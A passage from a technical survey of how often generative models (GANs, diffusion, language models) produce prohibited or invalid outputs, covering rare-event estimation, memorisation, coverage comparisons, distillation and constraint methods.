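Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 takes five stages if one tenth of the samples survive each stage. In the ideal case, the estimate has a standard error of about 21%, and ordinary sampling would need 2.2 million samples to match it. Splitting needs extra generator runs for the moves in step 3, and it can still miss a group of violations if none of the early survivors lead towards it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies subset simulation, a closely related method, to language models whose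 inner workings the tester cannot see.

*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar procedure into the denoising steps of diffusion models. The method generates a population of samples together and steers each one towards the rare event as it removes the noise. Each sample has a weight that corrects for the steering. When a few samples dominate the total weight, the method copies those and drops the others. Poor steering makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

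One test of the method used a diffusion model that imitates a climate simulator. The event was an extremely hot and extremely dry July in the Pacific Northwest, at three levels of severity. The reference rates came from about ten million ordinary samples.

| Reference rate | Estimate divided by reference | Speed-up over ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10⁻³ | 0.97 | 9 times |
| 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 47 times |
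| 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.04 | 1,413 times |

The rarest event occurred only about 140 times in the reference sample, so the reference frequency has a standard error of about 8%, and the 4% difference is well within that. The estimates describe how often the model produces such a month, not how often the climate does, which is the right quantity for a violation rate. The steering requires an event defined by a threshold on a smooth quantity, such as average temperature, so a person's yes-or-no judgement would not be enough.

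Estimates for language models have been less accurate, although the events were also much rarer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular next token. The true probabilities lay between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each method could run the model 65,536 times. Importance sampling did best. Fitting a distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolating to the rare event did worse but still beat ordinary sampling.

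Importance sampling returns an estimate of zero if it finds no input that produces the rare output. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that this often happened for the rarest outputs. The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method, which applies multilevel splitting to the model's internal values, had less bias, but its errors varied more from one output to another. In a safety test, an overestimate may be the safer error, because an estimate of zero could lead a developer to release a harmful model.

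*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies whole answers instead of single tokens. It draws 1,000 samples per query from a model altered to give harmful answers more often, then reweights them to estimate how often the original model gives such answers. The estimates generally agreed with those from much larger samples drawn directly from the original model.

For a model that generates one token at a time, Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful answers and add up the exact probabilities that the model assigns to them. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the violation rate, because any harmful answers that the search missed can only add to the total. This method does not work for GANs because they do not give the probability of an output.

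### Why a probability density is not enough

Likelihood-trained models still need these tests, even though a developer can check whether a prohibited image has low density. Density is probability per unit of volume, so the chance of producing an image from some region depends on both the density there and the size of the region.

In many dimensions, a model may almost never produce samples near its point of highest density. A standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a 32-by-32 colour image, has its highest density at the origin. Yet almost all its samples lie about 55 units away, where the density is lower by a factor of about 10⁶⁶⁷. The much larger volume at that distance more than makes up for the lower density. The chance that a sample falls within half that distance of the origin is less than 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

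Density alone cannot identify the kind of images a model was trained on. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) showed that models trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects and animals, gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 images.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, attribute this to the effect in the Gaussian example. A model's samples come from its typical set, the region that holds nearly all the probability, which need not include the points of highest density. They therefore test whether a group of images has densities similar to those of the training data, rather than whether the densities are high. The test worked in several of the difficult cases but not all.

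*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) gives another explanation, which is that these models assign higher densities to simpler images regardless of content. Correcting the density for an estimate of the image's complexity made it a much better way to detect unfamiliar data. The two explanations are compatible, since simple images can have high densities while making up a tiny share of the possible outputs.

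Low densities do not guarantee a low violation rate either, because the rate is a total over every image in B.

### Copies of training records

When the training data are private, B includes every output that is too close to a training record. The simplest test is to find the nearest training image to each generated one and have a person inspect the closest pairs. As with coverage scores, comparing features works better than comparing pixels, but only if the features capture what identifies a person or record. Comparing pixels can also falsely flag plain images, such as clear skies, because they are close to many others.

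Real images held out of training show how closely a generated image can match a real one without copying. Suppose the held-out set is the same size as the training set and comes from the same distribution. If the generator is not biased towards its training images, each generated image is equally likely to have its nearest neighbour in either set. An excess of nearest neighbours in the training set suggests copying.

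This comparison can miss rare copying. If 1% of 10,000 generated images are copies, the expected number whose nearest neighbour is in the training set rises only from 5,000 to 5,050, which is within random variation. The developer therefore also has to examine the closest matches individually. The 3/n rule applies here too, so finding no copies in 10,000 samples is still consistent with as many as 3,000 copies in ten million.

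GANs sometimes copy training images. Arora and Zhang found no copies among the duplicates in their birthday test, but *Iterative Ensemble Training with Anti-Gradient Control for Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) cites work by Webster and colleagues in which GANs trained on faces occasionally produced them. It also cites a study by Somepalli and colleagues that found copying in Stable Diffusion.

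*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) compared diffusion models with GANs on CIFAR-10. Training images could be extracted from both, but the best diffusion model had memorised about twice as many as StyleGAN-ADA, a GAN with the same Fréchet Inception distance. Models that produced better images had generally memorised more, and StyleGAN-ADA had memorised about three times as many images as the weakest GANs. These figures count distinct training images, so they do not give the share of generated samples that are copies.

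Carlini and colleagues also ran membership tests, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a given record was in the training set. When the attack wrongly flagged only 0.1% of records outside the training set, it identified 50% of the training records for diffusion models and less than 30% for GANs. The share of flagged records that were in the training set also depends on how common training records are among the candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 was in the training set, only about a third of the records flagged for the diffusion model would be training records.

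A membership test can reveal private information even if the model never produces a copy. For example, knowing that a scan was in a dataset of cancer patients reveals the patient's diagnosis. An attack that performs poorly is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because a better attack might work.

One likely reason for the difference is that a GAN's generator never receives training images directly, while a diffusion model learns by reconstructing them. *Beware of diffusion models for synthesizing medical images*, a 2023 comparison using brain scans and chest X-rays, reaches a similar conclusion. It found that diffusion models trained on few patients or images were likely to memorise them, and that most earlier papers on such models did not mention the problem. But indirect training only partly protects a GAN, because the discriminator can memorise training images, as BigGAN's did.

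Even when a generator copies its training data often, it can be hard for any one person to find a copy of their own data. If a generator reproduces each of 100,000 training scans on average once per 100 million samples, one output in 1,000 is a copy. A patient who searched a million outputs for their own scan would have only about a 1% chance of finding it.

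## Comparing GANs with likelihood-trained models

Likelihood-trained models are reputed to cover the data better than GANs but produce worse samples. A fair test would change only the training objective and keep the architecture, data and sampling method fixed. Experiments close to this have found that the objective strongly affects likelihood. Its effect on coverage and the violation rate is much less consistent, and other choices often matter more.

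### One architecture trained both ways

Normalising flows made the first direct comparisons possible, because a flow gives the exact density of any image, whatever its training objective. In *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, Danihelka, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2017) trained one flow architecture both by maximum likelihood and as a Wasserstein GAN. The GAN-trained version assigned much lower densities to real images than the likelihood-trained version did.

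In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2018) compared adversarial training with maximum likelihood on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training gave good samples but worse likelihoods than a simple mixture model that had memorised the training images. Maximum likelihood gave good likelihoods but poorer samples, and training on both objectives at once gave a compromise.

Part of this conflict came from the models rather than the objectives. A variational autoencoder (VAE) usually treats the errors in different pixels as independent, which makes its samples blurry. Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues removed this assumption in *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) by adding an invertible network to the decoder, which let them train one model on both objectives. Its samples were close in quality to those of GANs, and its likelihoods were better than those of earlier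 hybrids.

A model can have a low likelihood without missing whole kinds of images. Suppose the data are Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, and a model has the right mean but half the right standard deviation in every direction. Its forward KL is 0.807 nats per dimension, or about 2,480 nats. The earlier generator that had almost lost one of its four modes had a forward KL of only 2.9 nats. Small errors spread over thousands of dimensions can therefore hide the effect of a missing mode on the likelihood.

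A more recent paper, *Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026), compares image quality instead of likelihood. It trains a GAN on ImageNet with almost the same transformer architecture as two established models, DiT (a diffusion model) and SiT (trained by flow matching). All three work in the same compressed image space. The table gives their FID scores (lower is better). Guidance is a setting that pushes samples towards the requested class.

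| Model | FID without guidance | FID with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| DiT, 250 steps | 9.62 | 2.27 |
| SiT, 250 steps | 8.30 | 2.06 |
| Adversarial flow model, one step | 3.98 | 2.38 |
| Adversarial flow model, two steps | 2.36 | 2.11 |

The one-step adversarial model performs much better than DiT and SiT without guidance, but slightly worse than them with it. The adversarial models learn guidance from a classifier during training, while DiT and SiT apply it during sampling.

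Lin and colleagues hypothesize that forward KL and squared error lead the unguided models to cover the data so broadly that they often produce unrealistic images, and that a discriminator may be better at identifying which errors matter. FID cannot test this hypothesis because it combines quality and variety in one score.

The adversarial model also needed a second loss. With the paired loss and both gradient penalties alone, training on this architecture diverged. An adversarial loss does not specify which latent input should produce which image, so the generator can keep changing its assignments. Lin and colleagues therefore gave the latent input as many dimensions as the compressed image, n, and added

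λ E[‖G(z) − z‖²]/n

to the generator's loss, which favours the assignment that moves the latent inputs least. In a test with a smaller model, the best FID after 20 epochs was about 54 with this term and more than 170 without it. The weight λ then has to shrink during training. After 100 epochs, a constant weight gave an FID of 29.4 and a shrinking one gave 8.51.

Changing how the model represents images had a larger effect than changing the objective. The same table in *Adversarial Flow Models* lists a version of SiT that learns its compressed image space together with the generator. Its FID without guidance is 1.69, compared with 8.30 for the original SiT and 3.98 for the one-step adversarial model.

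### Coverage scores for image generators

*CADMA* compares coverage directly but does not hold the architecture fixed. It scored 11 sets of 25,000 generated ImageNet images against 25,000 real ones. The average matched coverage was 0.708 for diffusion models, 0.527 for GANs and 0.515 for models that generate discrete tokens.

| Generator | Family | Precision | Matched coverage | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
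| ADM | Diffusion | 0.512 | 0.492 | 0.027 |
| ADM, guided | Diffusion | 0.589 | 0.674 | 0.034 |
| ADM, guided, with upsampling | Diffusion | 0.619 | 0.710 | 0.039 |
| LDM | Diffusion | 0.690 | 0.757 | 0.049 |
| DiT, guidance 1.5 | Diffusion | 0.731 | 0.786 | 0.042 |
| DiT, guidance 4.0 | Diffusion | 0.926 | 0.826 | 0.145 |
| MaskGIT | Discrete tokens | 0.553 | 0.619 | 0.051 |
| RQ-Transformer | Discrete tokens | 0.453 | 0.410 | 0.032 |
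| BigGAN | GAN | 0.531 | 0.461 | 0.113 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 0.504 | 0.571 | 0.057 |
| GigaGAN | GAN | 0.525 | 0.549 | 0.044 |

These averages favour diffusion models, but they do not show that likelihood training improves coverage. MaskGIT and RQ-Transformer turn an image into a grid of tokens and learn to predict the tokens by raising their probability. This is a form of likelihood training, yet the average for these two models is slightly below that of the GANs.

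Two models are too few to judge a family, and VAR, a newer model of the same kind, did much better. VAR predicts tokens from coarse to fine. With its original sampling method, it scored between 0.703 and 0.800, depending on network size, and every version scored better than all three GANs.

The diffusion average also depends on which settings the comparison includes. ADM appears three times and DiT twice, and at least four of the six diffusion entries use guidance. The one entry without guidance, plain ADM, scores 0.492, below both StyleGAN-XL and GigaGAN.

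Matched coverage partly measures quality, because a poor image may lie too far from every real image to count as a match. It is therefore fairer to compare generators with similar precision. Among those with precision between 0.50 and 0.56, the coverage scores are 0.461 for BigGAN, 0.492 for ADM, 0.549 for GigaGAN, 0.571 for StyleGAN-XL and 0.619 for MaskGIT. Diffusion has no advantage in this group. At higher precision, the largest VAR score with original sampling (0.800, at a precision of 0.735) is close to DiT's (0.786, at a precision of 0.731). None of the GANs reaches that precision, so the table doesn't show how a better GAN would compare.

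Results on other data are also mixed. On photographs of faces, the VAE Efficient-VDVAE had the highest precision of nine generators, but its matched coverage was only 0.417, lower than that of three of the six GANs. It also had the highest collapse score, at 0.223. A latent diffusion model had the best coverage, at 0.606. On images of bedrooms, three diffusion models scored 0.439, 0.530 and 0.687, and the best GAN, StyleGAN, scored 0.465. The diffusion models therefore differed more from each other than the lowest-scoring one did from StyleGAN.

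### Truncation, temperature and guidance

Sampling settings can change these comparisons without further training. Users of both families often adjust them to improve quality by reducing variety. If a study adjusts them for only one model, the effect may be mistaken for an effect of the training objective.

GANs such as BigGAN use truncation, which redraws any latent value outside a chosen range. This keeps the generator near the centre of its latent space, where its samples usually look better, but it also makes some outputs impossible. For example, if a generator produces a rare mode only when one latent value exceeds 1.28, that mode makes up 10% of its output without truncation, but truncating the latent values to between −1 and 1 removes it.

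Truncation can also raise the violation rate. In the earlier example with two equal modes, 8.0% of the samples fell in the gap, all from latent values between −0.1 and 0.1. The same truncation keeps all of these values but discards about a third of the others, so the share of samples in the gap rises to 11.7%.

Models that choose among discrete tokens use temperature. The model gives each option a score s, and the sampler chooses option i with probability

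exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

At a temperature of T = 1, sampling uses the distribution the model learned. Lowering T makes likely options more likely. For example, T = 0.5 changes probabilities of 90% and 10% to 98.8% and 1.2%. This reduces violations if the prohibited option is the rare one and increases them if it is the common one.

Diffusion models usually rely on classifier-free guidance. At each step, the network estimates the score, the gradient of the log-density, once with the prompt and once without it. The sampler then uses

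score = s₀ + w(s_c − s₀),

where s_c is the estimate with the prompt, s₀ is the estimate without it and w is the strength. A strength of 1 gives ordinary sampling for the prompt, and a larger one favours images that are especially typical of it.

Stronger guidance can raise a model's coverage score and its collapse score together. In *CADMA*, increasing DiT's guidance strength from 1.5 to 4.0 raised precision from 0.731 to 0.926 and matched coverage from 0.786 to 0.826, because more samples were close enough to a real image to count. The collapse score more than tripled, from 0.042 to 0.145, which is higher than BigGAN's. VAR's smoother sampling option showed the same pattern. Developers should therefore test each model at several settings, compare coverage at equal precision, and measure the violation rate at the setting that users will have.

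### Which outputs a model can produce

Language models and GANs also differ in their support, the set of outputs they can produce. A language model's softmax (the formula above with T = 1) gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can produce any string up to the length limit. If even one of these strings is prohibited, the model's violation rate is above zero unless its outputs are further restricted.

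A model with full support can still give some outputs probabilities so small that they will never appear in practice. For example, if each token in a 20-token string has a probability of one in a million, the string has a probability of 10⁻¹²⁰.

A GAN can produce only the outputs that some latent input maps to. If a generator maps 64 latent numbers to the 196,608 colour values of a 256-by-256-pixel image, its possible outputs have zero volume in the space of all such images. A particular photograph is almost certainly not among them, although a close copy may be. If none of the possible outputs is prohibited, the violation rate is exactly zero, but developers have no practical way to confirm this for a large generator.

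The training objective alone does not determine a model's support. In theory, VAEs and diffusion models add noise that makes every image possible, but users often leave out the final noise. DiT, SiT and the adversarial flow models all produce 4,096 numbers and pass them to the same kind of decoder, so they can produce only images that the decoder can output. Language models can also lose support, because many systems sample only from the most likely tokens at each step and give all other tokens zero probability.

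### Broken constraints in tables

Violation rates can be compared directly on tabular data because a program can check each row. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024), in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, trained five models on six datasets, each with 4 to 31 known constraints. For example, a patient's highest recorded haemoglobin level cannot be lower than the lowest one. The table gives the percentage of generated rows that break at least one constraint for three GANs and for TVAE, a variational autoencoder.

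| Dataset | WGAN | TableGAN | CTGAN | TVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 11.1 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| WiDS | 98.2 | 96.4 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| LCLD | 100.0 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 3.9 |
| Heloc | 57.0 | 45.6 | 41.6 | 55.5 |
| FSP | 70.7 | 71.6 | 74.3 | 66.4 |
| News | 45.6 | 72.6 | 54.3 | 50.3 |

On WiDS, which contains medical measurements, almost every row from all four models broke a constraint. On LCLD, a table of loans, 100% of WGAN's rows and 3.9% of TVAE's did. The other two GANs had rates of 6.1% and 11.8% on LCLD, so WGAN's failure there is not typical of adversarial training. CTGAN and TVAE are the most similar pair, because the same researchers developed both and prepared the data for them in the same way. TVAE's rate was clearly lower than CTGAN's on LCLD, higher on Heloc, and about the same on URL and WiDS.

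Rates can be this high even if a model rarely breaks any one constraint. If a table has 31 constraints and each fails independently in 9% of rows, about 95% of rows contain at least one violation.

Ties in the data are another possible cause. A patient who had only one blood test has equal highest and lowest values. A model that adds a small independent error to each value puts them in the wrong order half the time. With ten such pairs, only one row in 1,024 has every pair in the right order. Neither training objective fixes this if the model cannot make two columns exactly equal.

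General measures of realism did not reveal the violations. Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish generated rows from real ones. TVAE's rows were the hardest to distinguish, with an average F1 score of 0.869 across all the datasets, compared with 0.902 to 0.945 for the GANs. Yet 99.9% of TVAE's rows for WiDS were invalid.

*Beyond the Convexity Assumption* (Stoian and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested the same five models on more complex rules, such as a minimum house price that depends on the postcode. Because the rules differ, the rates are not comparable with those from 2024. On the housing data, every row from every model broke at least one rule.

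Likelihood training did better on two of the other four datasets. On CCS, TVAE's violation rate was 16.9%, while the GANs' rates ranged from 44.7% to 78.5%. On Heloc, TVAE's rate was 44.9%, compared with 56.6% for the best GAN. CTGAN did better on LCLD, with 7.1% to TVAE's 10.3%, and both CTGAN and TableGAN had slightly lower rates than TVAE on URL. TVAE thus avoided some of the worst failures of individual GANs, but its objective did not reliably keep the violation rate low.

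### Validity of generated molecules

In molecule generation, the representation can strongly affect how often outputs are valid. GuacaMol, a 2019 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, includes several models that generate molecules as text. A recurrent network trained by maximum likelihood produced valid molecules 95.9% of the time, a VAE 87.0% and a GAN called ORGAN 37.9%. DiGress, a later diffusion model that generates molecules as graphs, reached 85.2% on the same benchmark.

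The text-based results favour likelihood training, but MolGAN, which is rewarded directly for producing valid molecules, shows that a GAN can also achieve high validity. The junction-tree VAE avoids invalid outputs by design. It assembles molecules from valid fragments and checks that they fit together, so all its outputs are chemically valid, whatever it has learned about their frequencies.

### Compressing a diffusion model into a few steps

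The distinction between the two families becomes less clear when developers compress a diffusion model so that it needs only one or a few steps. The original model, the teacher, learned through an objective related to likelihood, but the faster student often learns through reverse KL, an adversarial loss or both. Distribution matching distillation (DMD) uses reverse KL. One round works as follows:

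1. The student produces an image, and the algorithm adds a random amount of noise to it.
2. The frozen teacher estimates the score of the noisy image under the teacher's distribution.
3. A second diffusion model, trained on the student's outputs, estimates the score under the student's distribution.
4. The student changes its weights to move the image in the direction of the teacher's score minus its own.
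5. The second model trains on new student images to keep up with the change.

*Data-Forcing Distillation* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this procedure can lose modes because it compares the two scores only at images the student produces, so it may receive no signal about the missing ones.

Suppose, for example, that the teacher has eight equally common, well-separated modes and the student reproduces four of them perfectly. The student's density in those four modes is twice the teacher's, so the reverse KL is log 2. But doubling a density does not change the gradient of its logarithm, which is the score. The student's and teacher's scores are therefore equal on every image the student generates, and the update is zero even though half the modes are missing.

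Adding enough noise blurs the eight modes into one another, so the two scores differ and the update pulls some samples towards the missing modes. High noise levels are therefore especially important for coverage.

The teacher's guidance can spoil this signal. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *1.x-Distill*, point out that DMD methods usually compute the teacher's score with strong guidance, so the student learns a distribution that already favours typical images. They turn guidance off at high noise levels, where the student learns the overall structure of an image, and keep it at lower levels to preserve detail. They report that this improves diversity, which suggests that reverse KL is not the only reason the student loses diversity.

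#### How much diversity students lose

Chen and colleagues measured the loss of diversity in a text-to-video model. They compressed Wan2.1-1.3B into a student model that needs four steps, then generated eight videos for each of 140 prompts. Visual diversity measures how much the videos for one prompt differ in the features of a pretrained network. Camera diversity measures how far apart the cameras end up. DMD2 is a version of DMD with an added adversarial loss.

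| Model | Visual diversity | Camera diversity | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.301 | 30.6 | 0.899 |
| DMD2 student | 0.190 | 9.1 | 0.901 |
| Student after repair | 0.205 | 18.5 | 0.906 |

The DMD2 student lost 37% of the teacher's visual diversity and 70% of the teacher's camera diversity, but its quality score rose slightly. A developer who looked only at quality would have missed the loss of diversity.

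The repair, Data-Forcing Distillation, changes one line of the training code. In half of the updates, the teacher computes its score at a video from a training collection instead of at the student's own video. This gives the student information about cases it does not produce. The method recovered about 44% of the lost camera diversity but only 14% of the lost visual diversity.

The method works only if the student's videos are already close to those in the collection. When Chen and colleagues started from the teacher's weights without first training with DMD2, the student did not converge. The collection came from a larger version of Wan, so the "real" videos in this experiment were also generated. The diversity scores measure variation among videos generated from the same prompt, so a student could improve on them while still omitting rare cases.

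Coverage can also fall in fast generators that use neither reverse KL nor an adversarial loss. *CADMA* includes a consistency model, which learns to jump directly towards the end of denoising. On bedroom images, the consistency model nearly matched the precision of iDDPM, an ordinary diffusion model (0.377 compared with 0.383), but its matched coverage was only 0.288, compared with 0.530 for iDDPM. The number of sampling steps may therefore matter as well as the objective.

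Experiments with adversarial flow models suggest that network depth is one reason. A 112-layer generator had an FID of 1.94 in one step, slightly better than the 2.02 of a 28-layer model that ran four times. Both models used the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation per image. This supports the earlier argument that repeated passes help a generator make sharper changes between outputs, but FID does not show whether the deeper model covered more modes.

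#### Adversarial distillation in ROAD

Li and colleagues' method, ROAD, uses only an adversarial loss. The student starts with the teacher's weights, then trains on 500,000 real images without further use of the teacher. On 10,000 prompts from the COCO dataset, a one-step student of the image generator SDXL had an FID of 11.03, compared with 19.29 for the teacher. A student of SD3.5-M had an FID of 13.73, compared with 18.01 for its teacher.

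A student with a lower FID does not necessarily cover more modes than its teacher. FID compares generated images with real photographs. ROAD trains the student on real images, while the teachers used guidance that can move their outputs away from ordinary photographs. Li and colleagues also chose the saved version with the best FID. None of their other scores isolates coverage, since they measure how well an image matches its prompt and how much people are likely to prefer it.

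ROAD's training also shows how an adversarial loss can leave differences between real and generated images uncorrected. Its discriminator receives a random mixture of features from a frozen vision network. When the mixture stayed fixed, image quality first improved and then deteriorated. Real and generated images became harder to tell apart using the fixed mixture than using a newly drawn one. The generator had thus matched the data best in the features to which its discriminator was most sensitive. Drawing a new mixture every 5,000 steps lowered the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08, and a stronger gradient penalty lowered it to 11.03.

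#### Prohibited outputs from teacher to student

The main results for ROAD and Data-Forcing Distillation do not compare how often the teacher and student produce prohibited outputs. Chen and colleagues do show new kinds of invalid output in image-to-video DMD2 students. An extra cowboy appeared in one scene, and vehicles passed through each other in a different scene. These individual examples do not show how often such errors occur or whether the teacher makes them less often.

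If the student drops modes, the rate of prohibited outputs could rise or fall, as with any collapsed generator. The rate also depends on the source of the training signal. DMD trains the student to imitate the teacher, including any changes developers made to prevent prohibited outputs. ROAD's discriminator compares the student only with real images. If those images include prohibited material, training can push the student to produce it, even if the teacher had learned not to.

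Developers need to test the student as a new model, with the same prompts, detector and rules they used for the teacher. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the rate of prohibited outputs from 0.1% to 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level, they would need about 23,500 independent outputs from each model.

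## Removing prohibited outputs through data, loss, architecture and filters

Neither adversarial nor likelihood training excludes prohibited outputs on its own, so developers have to add information about what is prohibited. They can add it to the training data, the loss or the generator's architecture. After training, they can also edit the generator's weights or reject some of its samples.

### Filtering the training data

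The simplest method is to check the training set with a validity oracle, delete everything it flags, and train on the rest. An ideal GAN then reproduces only the permitted data, in their original proportions.

Errors in the classifier used to filter the training data carry over to the generator. If 0.2% of the data is prohibited and the classifier catches 95% of it, about 0.01% of the remaining data is still prohibited, and an ideal generator produces such images at the same rate. False alarms reduce coverage, and they may fall mostly on one kind of image. A nudity detector that wrongly flags only 1% of permitted photographs could still flag most medical images of skin, and the generator would not learn from the flagged images.

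A model trained only on allowed data can still produce prohibited outputs. Kong and Chaudhuri (2022) give a one-dimensional example in *Data Redaction from Pre-trained GANs*. The data follow a standard Gaussian, and every value at least 1.5 away from zero is prohibited, which is 13.4% of the data. With unlimited data, deleting those values leaves a standard deviation of 0.74. A Gaussian fitted to the remaining data by maximum likelihood still puts 4.3% of its samples in the prohibited region, because its density cannot drop to zero at the cutoff.

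Neural networks are more flexible, but *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (2026) notes that their finite capacity can still keep them from reaching a required rate of valid outputs, even with enough valid training data. *Logic-Guided Vector Fields for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2026) notes that flow models can move samples into forbidden regions during generation and so produce invalid outputs, even when their target distribution is entirely valid.

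Filtering the training set does not stop a generator from producing combinations that are absent from it, because there are no examples of them to delete. If developers remove every image that shows a child with a weapon, the training set still contains children and weapons separately, and the generator may combine them, much as Zhao and colleagues' models produced new combinations of familiar digits.

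Developers cannot delete every sensitive record when the whole dataset is private, but they can train with differential privacy. This limits how much any single record can change the trained model, usually by adding noise during training. Stoian and colleagues mention two GANs for tabular data that use it, DPGAN and PATE-GAN. Differential privacy reduces coverage, because a model that barely responds to any single record cannot learn a case that appears in only one.

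### Negative examples in the loss

Filtering discards the prohibited examples, although they show where the permitted region ends. Rumi-GAN, introduced in *Teaching a GAN What Not to Learn* (Asokan and Seelamantula, 2020), keeps them and trains the discriminator to reject them.

Write p⁺ for the distribution of permitted examples and p⁻ for that of the negative ones. The discriminator's training raises

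α⁺ E[log D(x)] over p⁺ + E[log(1 − D(x))] over q + α⁻ E[log(1 − D(x))] over p⁻,

where α⁺ and α⁻ are weights that the developer chooses. At each output x, this has the form a log y + b log(1 − y), with a = α⁺p⁺(x), b = q(x) + α⁻p⁻(x) and y = D(x). As in the original GAN, the maximum is at a/(a + b), so the optimal discriminator is

D(x) = α⁺p⁺(x) / (α⁺p⁺(x) + q(x) + α⁻p⁻(x)).

An output that occurs only among the negative examples scores 0, even if the generator has never produced it. Ordinary training on unfiltered data would instead push that generator towards producing it.

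Asokan and Seelamantula give the ideal generator as (1 + α⁻)p⁺ − α⁻p⁻. This formula is negative wherever only negative examples occur, so it needs a correction. At the optimum, log(1 − D(x)) has the same value for every output that the generator produces, which makes q(x) + α⁻p⁻(x) a fixed multiple of p⁺(x). Since q cannot be negative,

q(x) = max(0, c·p⁺(x) − α⁻p⁻(x)),

where c is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If no output occurs in both sets of examples, c is 1 and q equals p⁺, so in the ideal case the generator covers all the permitted data and its violation rate is zero.

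Overlap between the permitted data and the negative examples reduces coverage. Suppose the permitted data have four equally common modes, and half of the negative examples look like the fourth. With α⁻ = 0.5, the ideal generator produces the fourth mode 6.25% of the time instead of 25%. With α⁻ = 1, it drops the mode completely, so carelessly chosen negative examples can cause mode dropping even when training works perfectly.

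Asokan and Seelamantula tested a least-squares version of the loss on handwritten digits, with even digits as permitted examples and odd digits as negative ones. The generated images consistently showed even digits and were sharper than those of a GAN trained on even digits alone. Asokan and Seelamantula did not report how often odd digits appeared.

The method also helped a GAN learn rare classes. When only 200 images of one digit were available, adding the other digits as negative examples lowered the average FID from 128.6 to 118.9. On photographs of faces, FID fell from 226.3 to 169.3, though even the improved scores are very poor.

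#### Making negative examples from real images

Developers who lack negative examples can make them by damaging real images, for instance by cutting an image into tiles and shuffling them. In *Negative Data Augmentation*, Sinha, Ayush and colleagues (2021) train the discriminator to classify these damaged images as fake, along with the generator's outputs. They prove that the ideal generator still matches the data distribution if no damaged image could be a real one.

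On CIFAR-10, training BigGAN with tile-shuffled images as negative examples lowered its FID from 18.64 to 12.61. Before this training, its discriminator gave an image and its shuffled version nearly the same score. Using Gaussian noise as the negative examples left FID almost unchanged at 18.72, probably because the discriminator could already reject noise. The most useful negative examples are close to real images but not valid.

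Using mirror images as negative examples raised the FID to 124.32. A mirrored photograph is usually as plausible as the original, so these examples violate the no-overlap condition. In the ideal game, negative examples with the same distribution as the data would do no harm, because the formula above still gives q = p. The harm therefore arises in actual training, probably because the discriminator learns to recognise the particular images in the training set and reject their mirror images.

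#### A test on game levels

In *Controllable Game Level Generation*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2024) could count violations because a program can check whether a player could finish a game level. For each of two games, they made 9,000 playable and 9,000 unplayable level segments. They compared a plain GAN, trained only on playable segments, with Rumi-GAN and a conditional GAN that received labels for both kinds. The table gives the percentage of playable levels among 500 from each model.

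| Game | Plain GAN | Rumi-GAN | Conditional GAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | 67.8 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Cave | 87.0 | 89.6 | 66.6 |

Rumi-GAN's gains of 4.2 and 2.6 points are less than 1.5 times their standard errors, so they could be due to chance. Even with thousands of negative examples, 28% of the Mario levels it generated were unplayable.

A second experiment required levels to be playable and to contain an exact number of pipes or treasures. The negative examples now included playable levels with the wrong number. On average, Rumi-GAN met both requirements in 18.8% of Mario levels, compared with 24.0% for the plain GAN. For levels with three pipes, Rumi-GAN's rate was 0%, compared with 12.8% for the plain GAN. Bazzaz and Cooper suggest that the model needs information about which requirement each negative example breaks. Overlap between positive and negative examples may also have contributed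 to the lower rates, since a playable level with two pipes looks much like one with three.

### Constraint layers

A constraint layer is a fixed calculation at the end of the generator that changes any invalid output into a valid one. Stoian and colleagues built one for tables whose rules are linear inequalities. Their example has two columns and two rules: x₁ must be at least x₂, and x₂ must be greater than 5. The layer works as follows:

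1. Choose an order for the columns, here x₁ and then x₂.
2. Work out which values of x₁ leave room for a valid x₂. Since x₂ must be above 5 and no greater than x₁, x₁ must also be above 5. This step happens once, before training.
3. For each generated row, leave x₁ alone if it is above 5. Otherwise set it just above 5.
4. With x₁ now fixed, move x₂ to the nearest value that is above 5 and no greater than x₁.

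If "just above" means 0.1 more, the row (7, 3) becomes (7, 5.1) and (3, 3) becomes (5.1, 5.1). Without step 2, the layer could leave x₁ at 3, and then no value of x₂ would satisfy both rules.

With more columns, step 2 begins with the last column. It pairs every lower bound on that column with every upper bound, which produces rules that no longer involve that column. It then moves to the column before it. The number of rules can grow exponentially in the worst case. Stoian and colleagues did not encounter this growth, and in 29 of 30 tests the layer added at most 0.03 seconds to the time to generate 1,000 rows.

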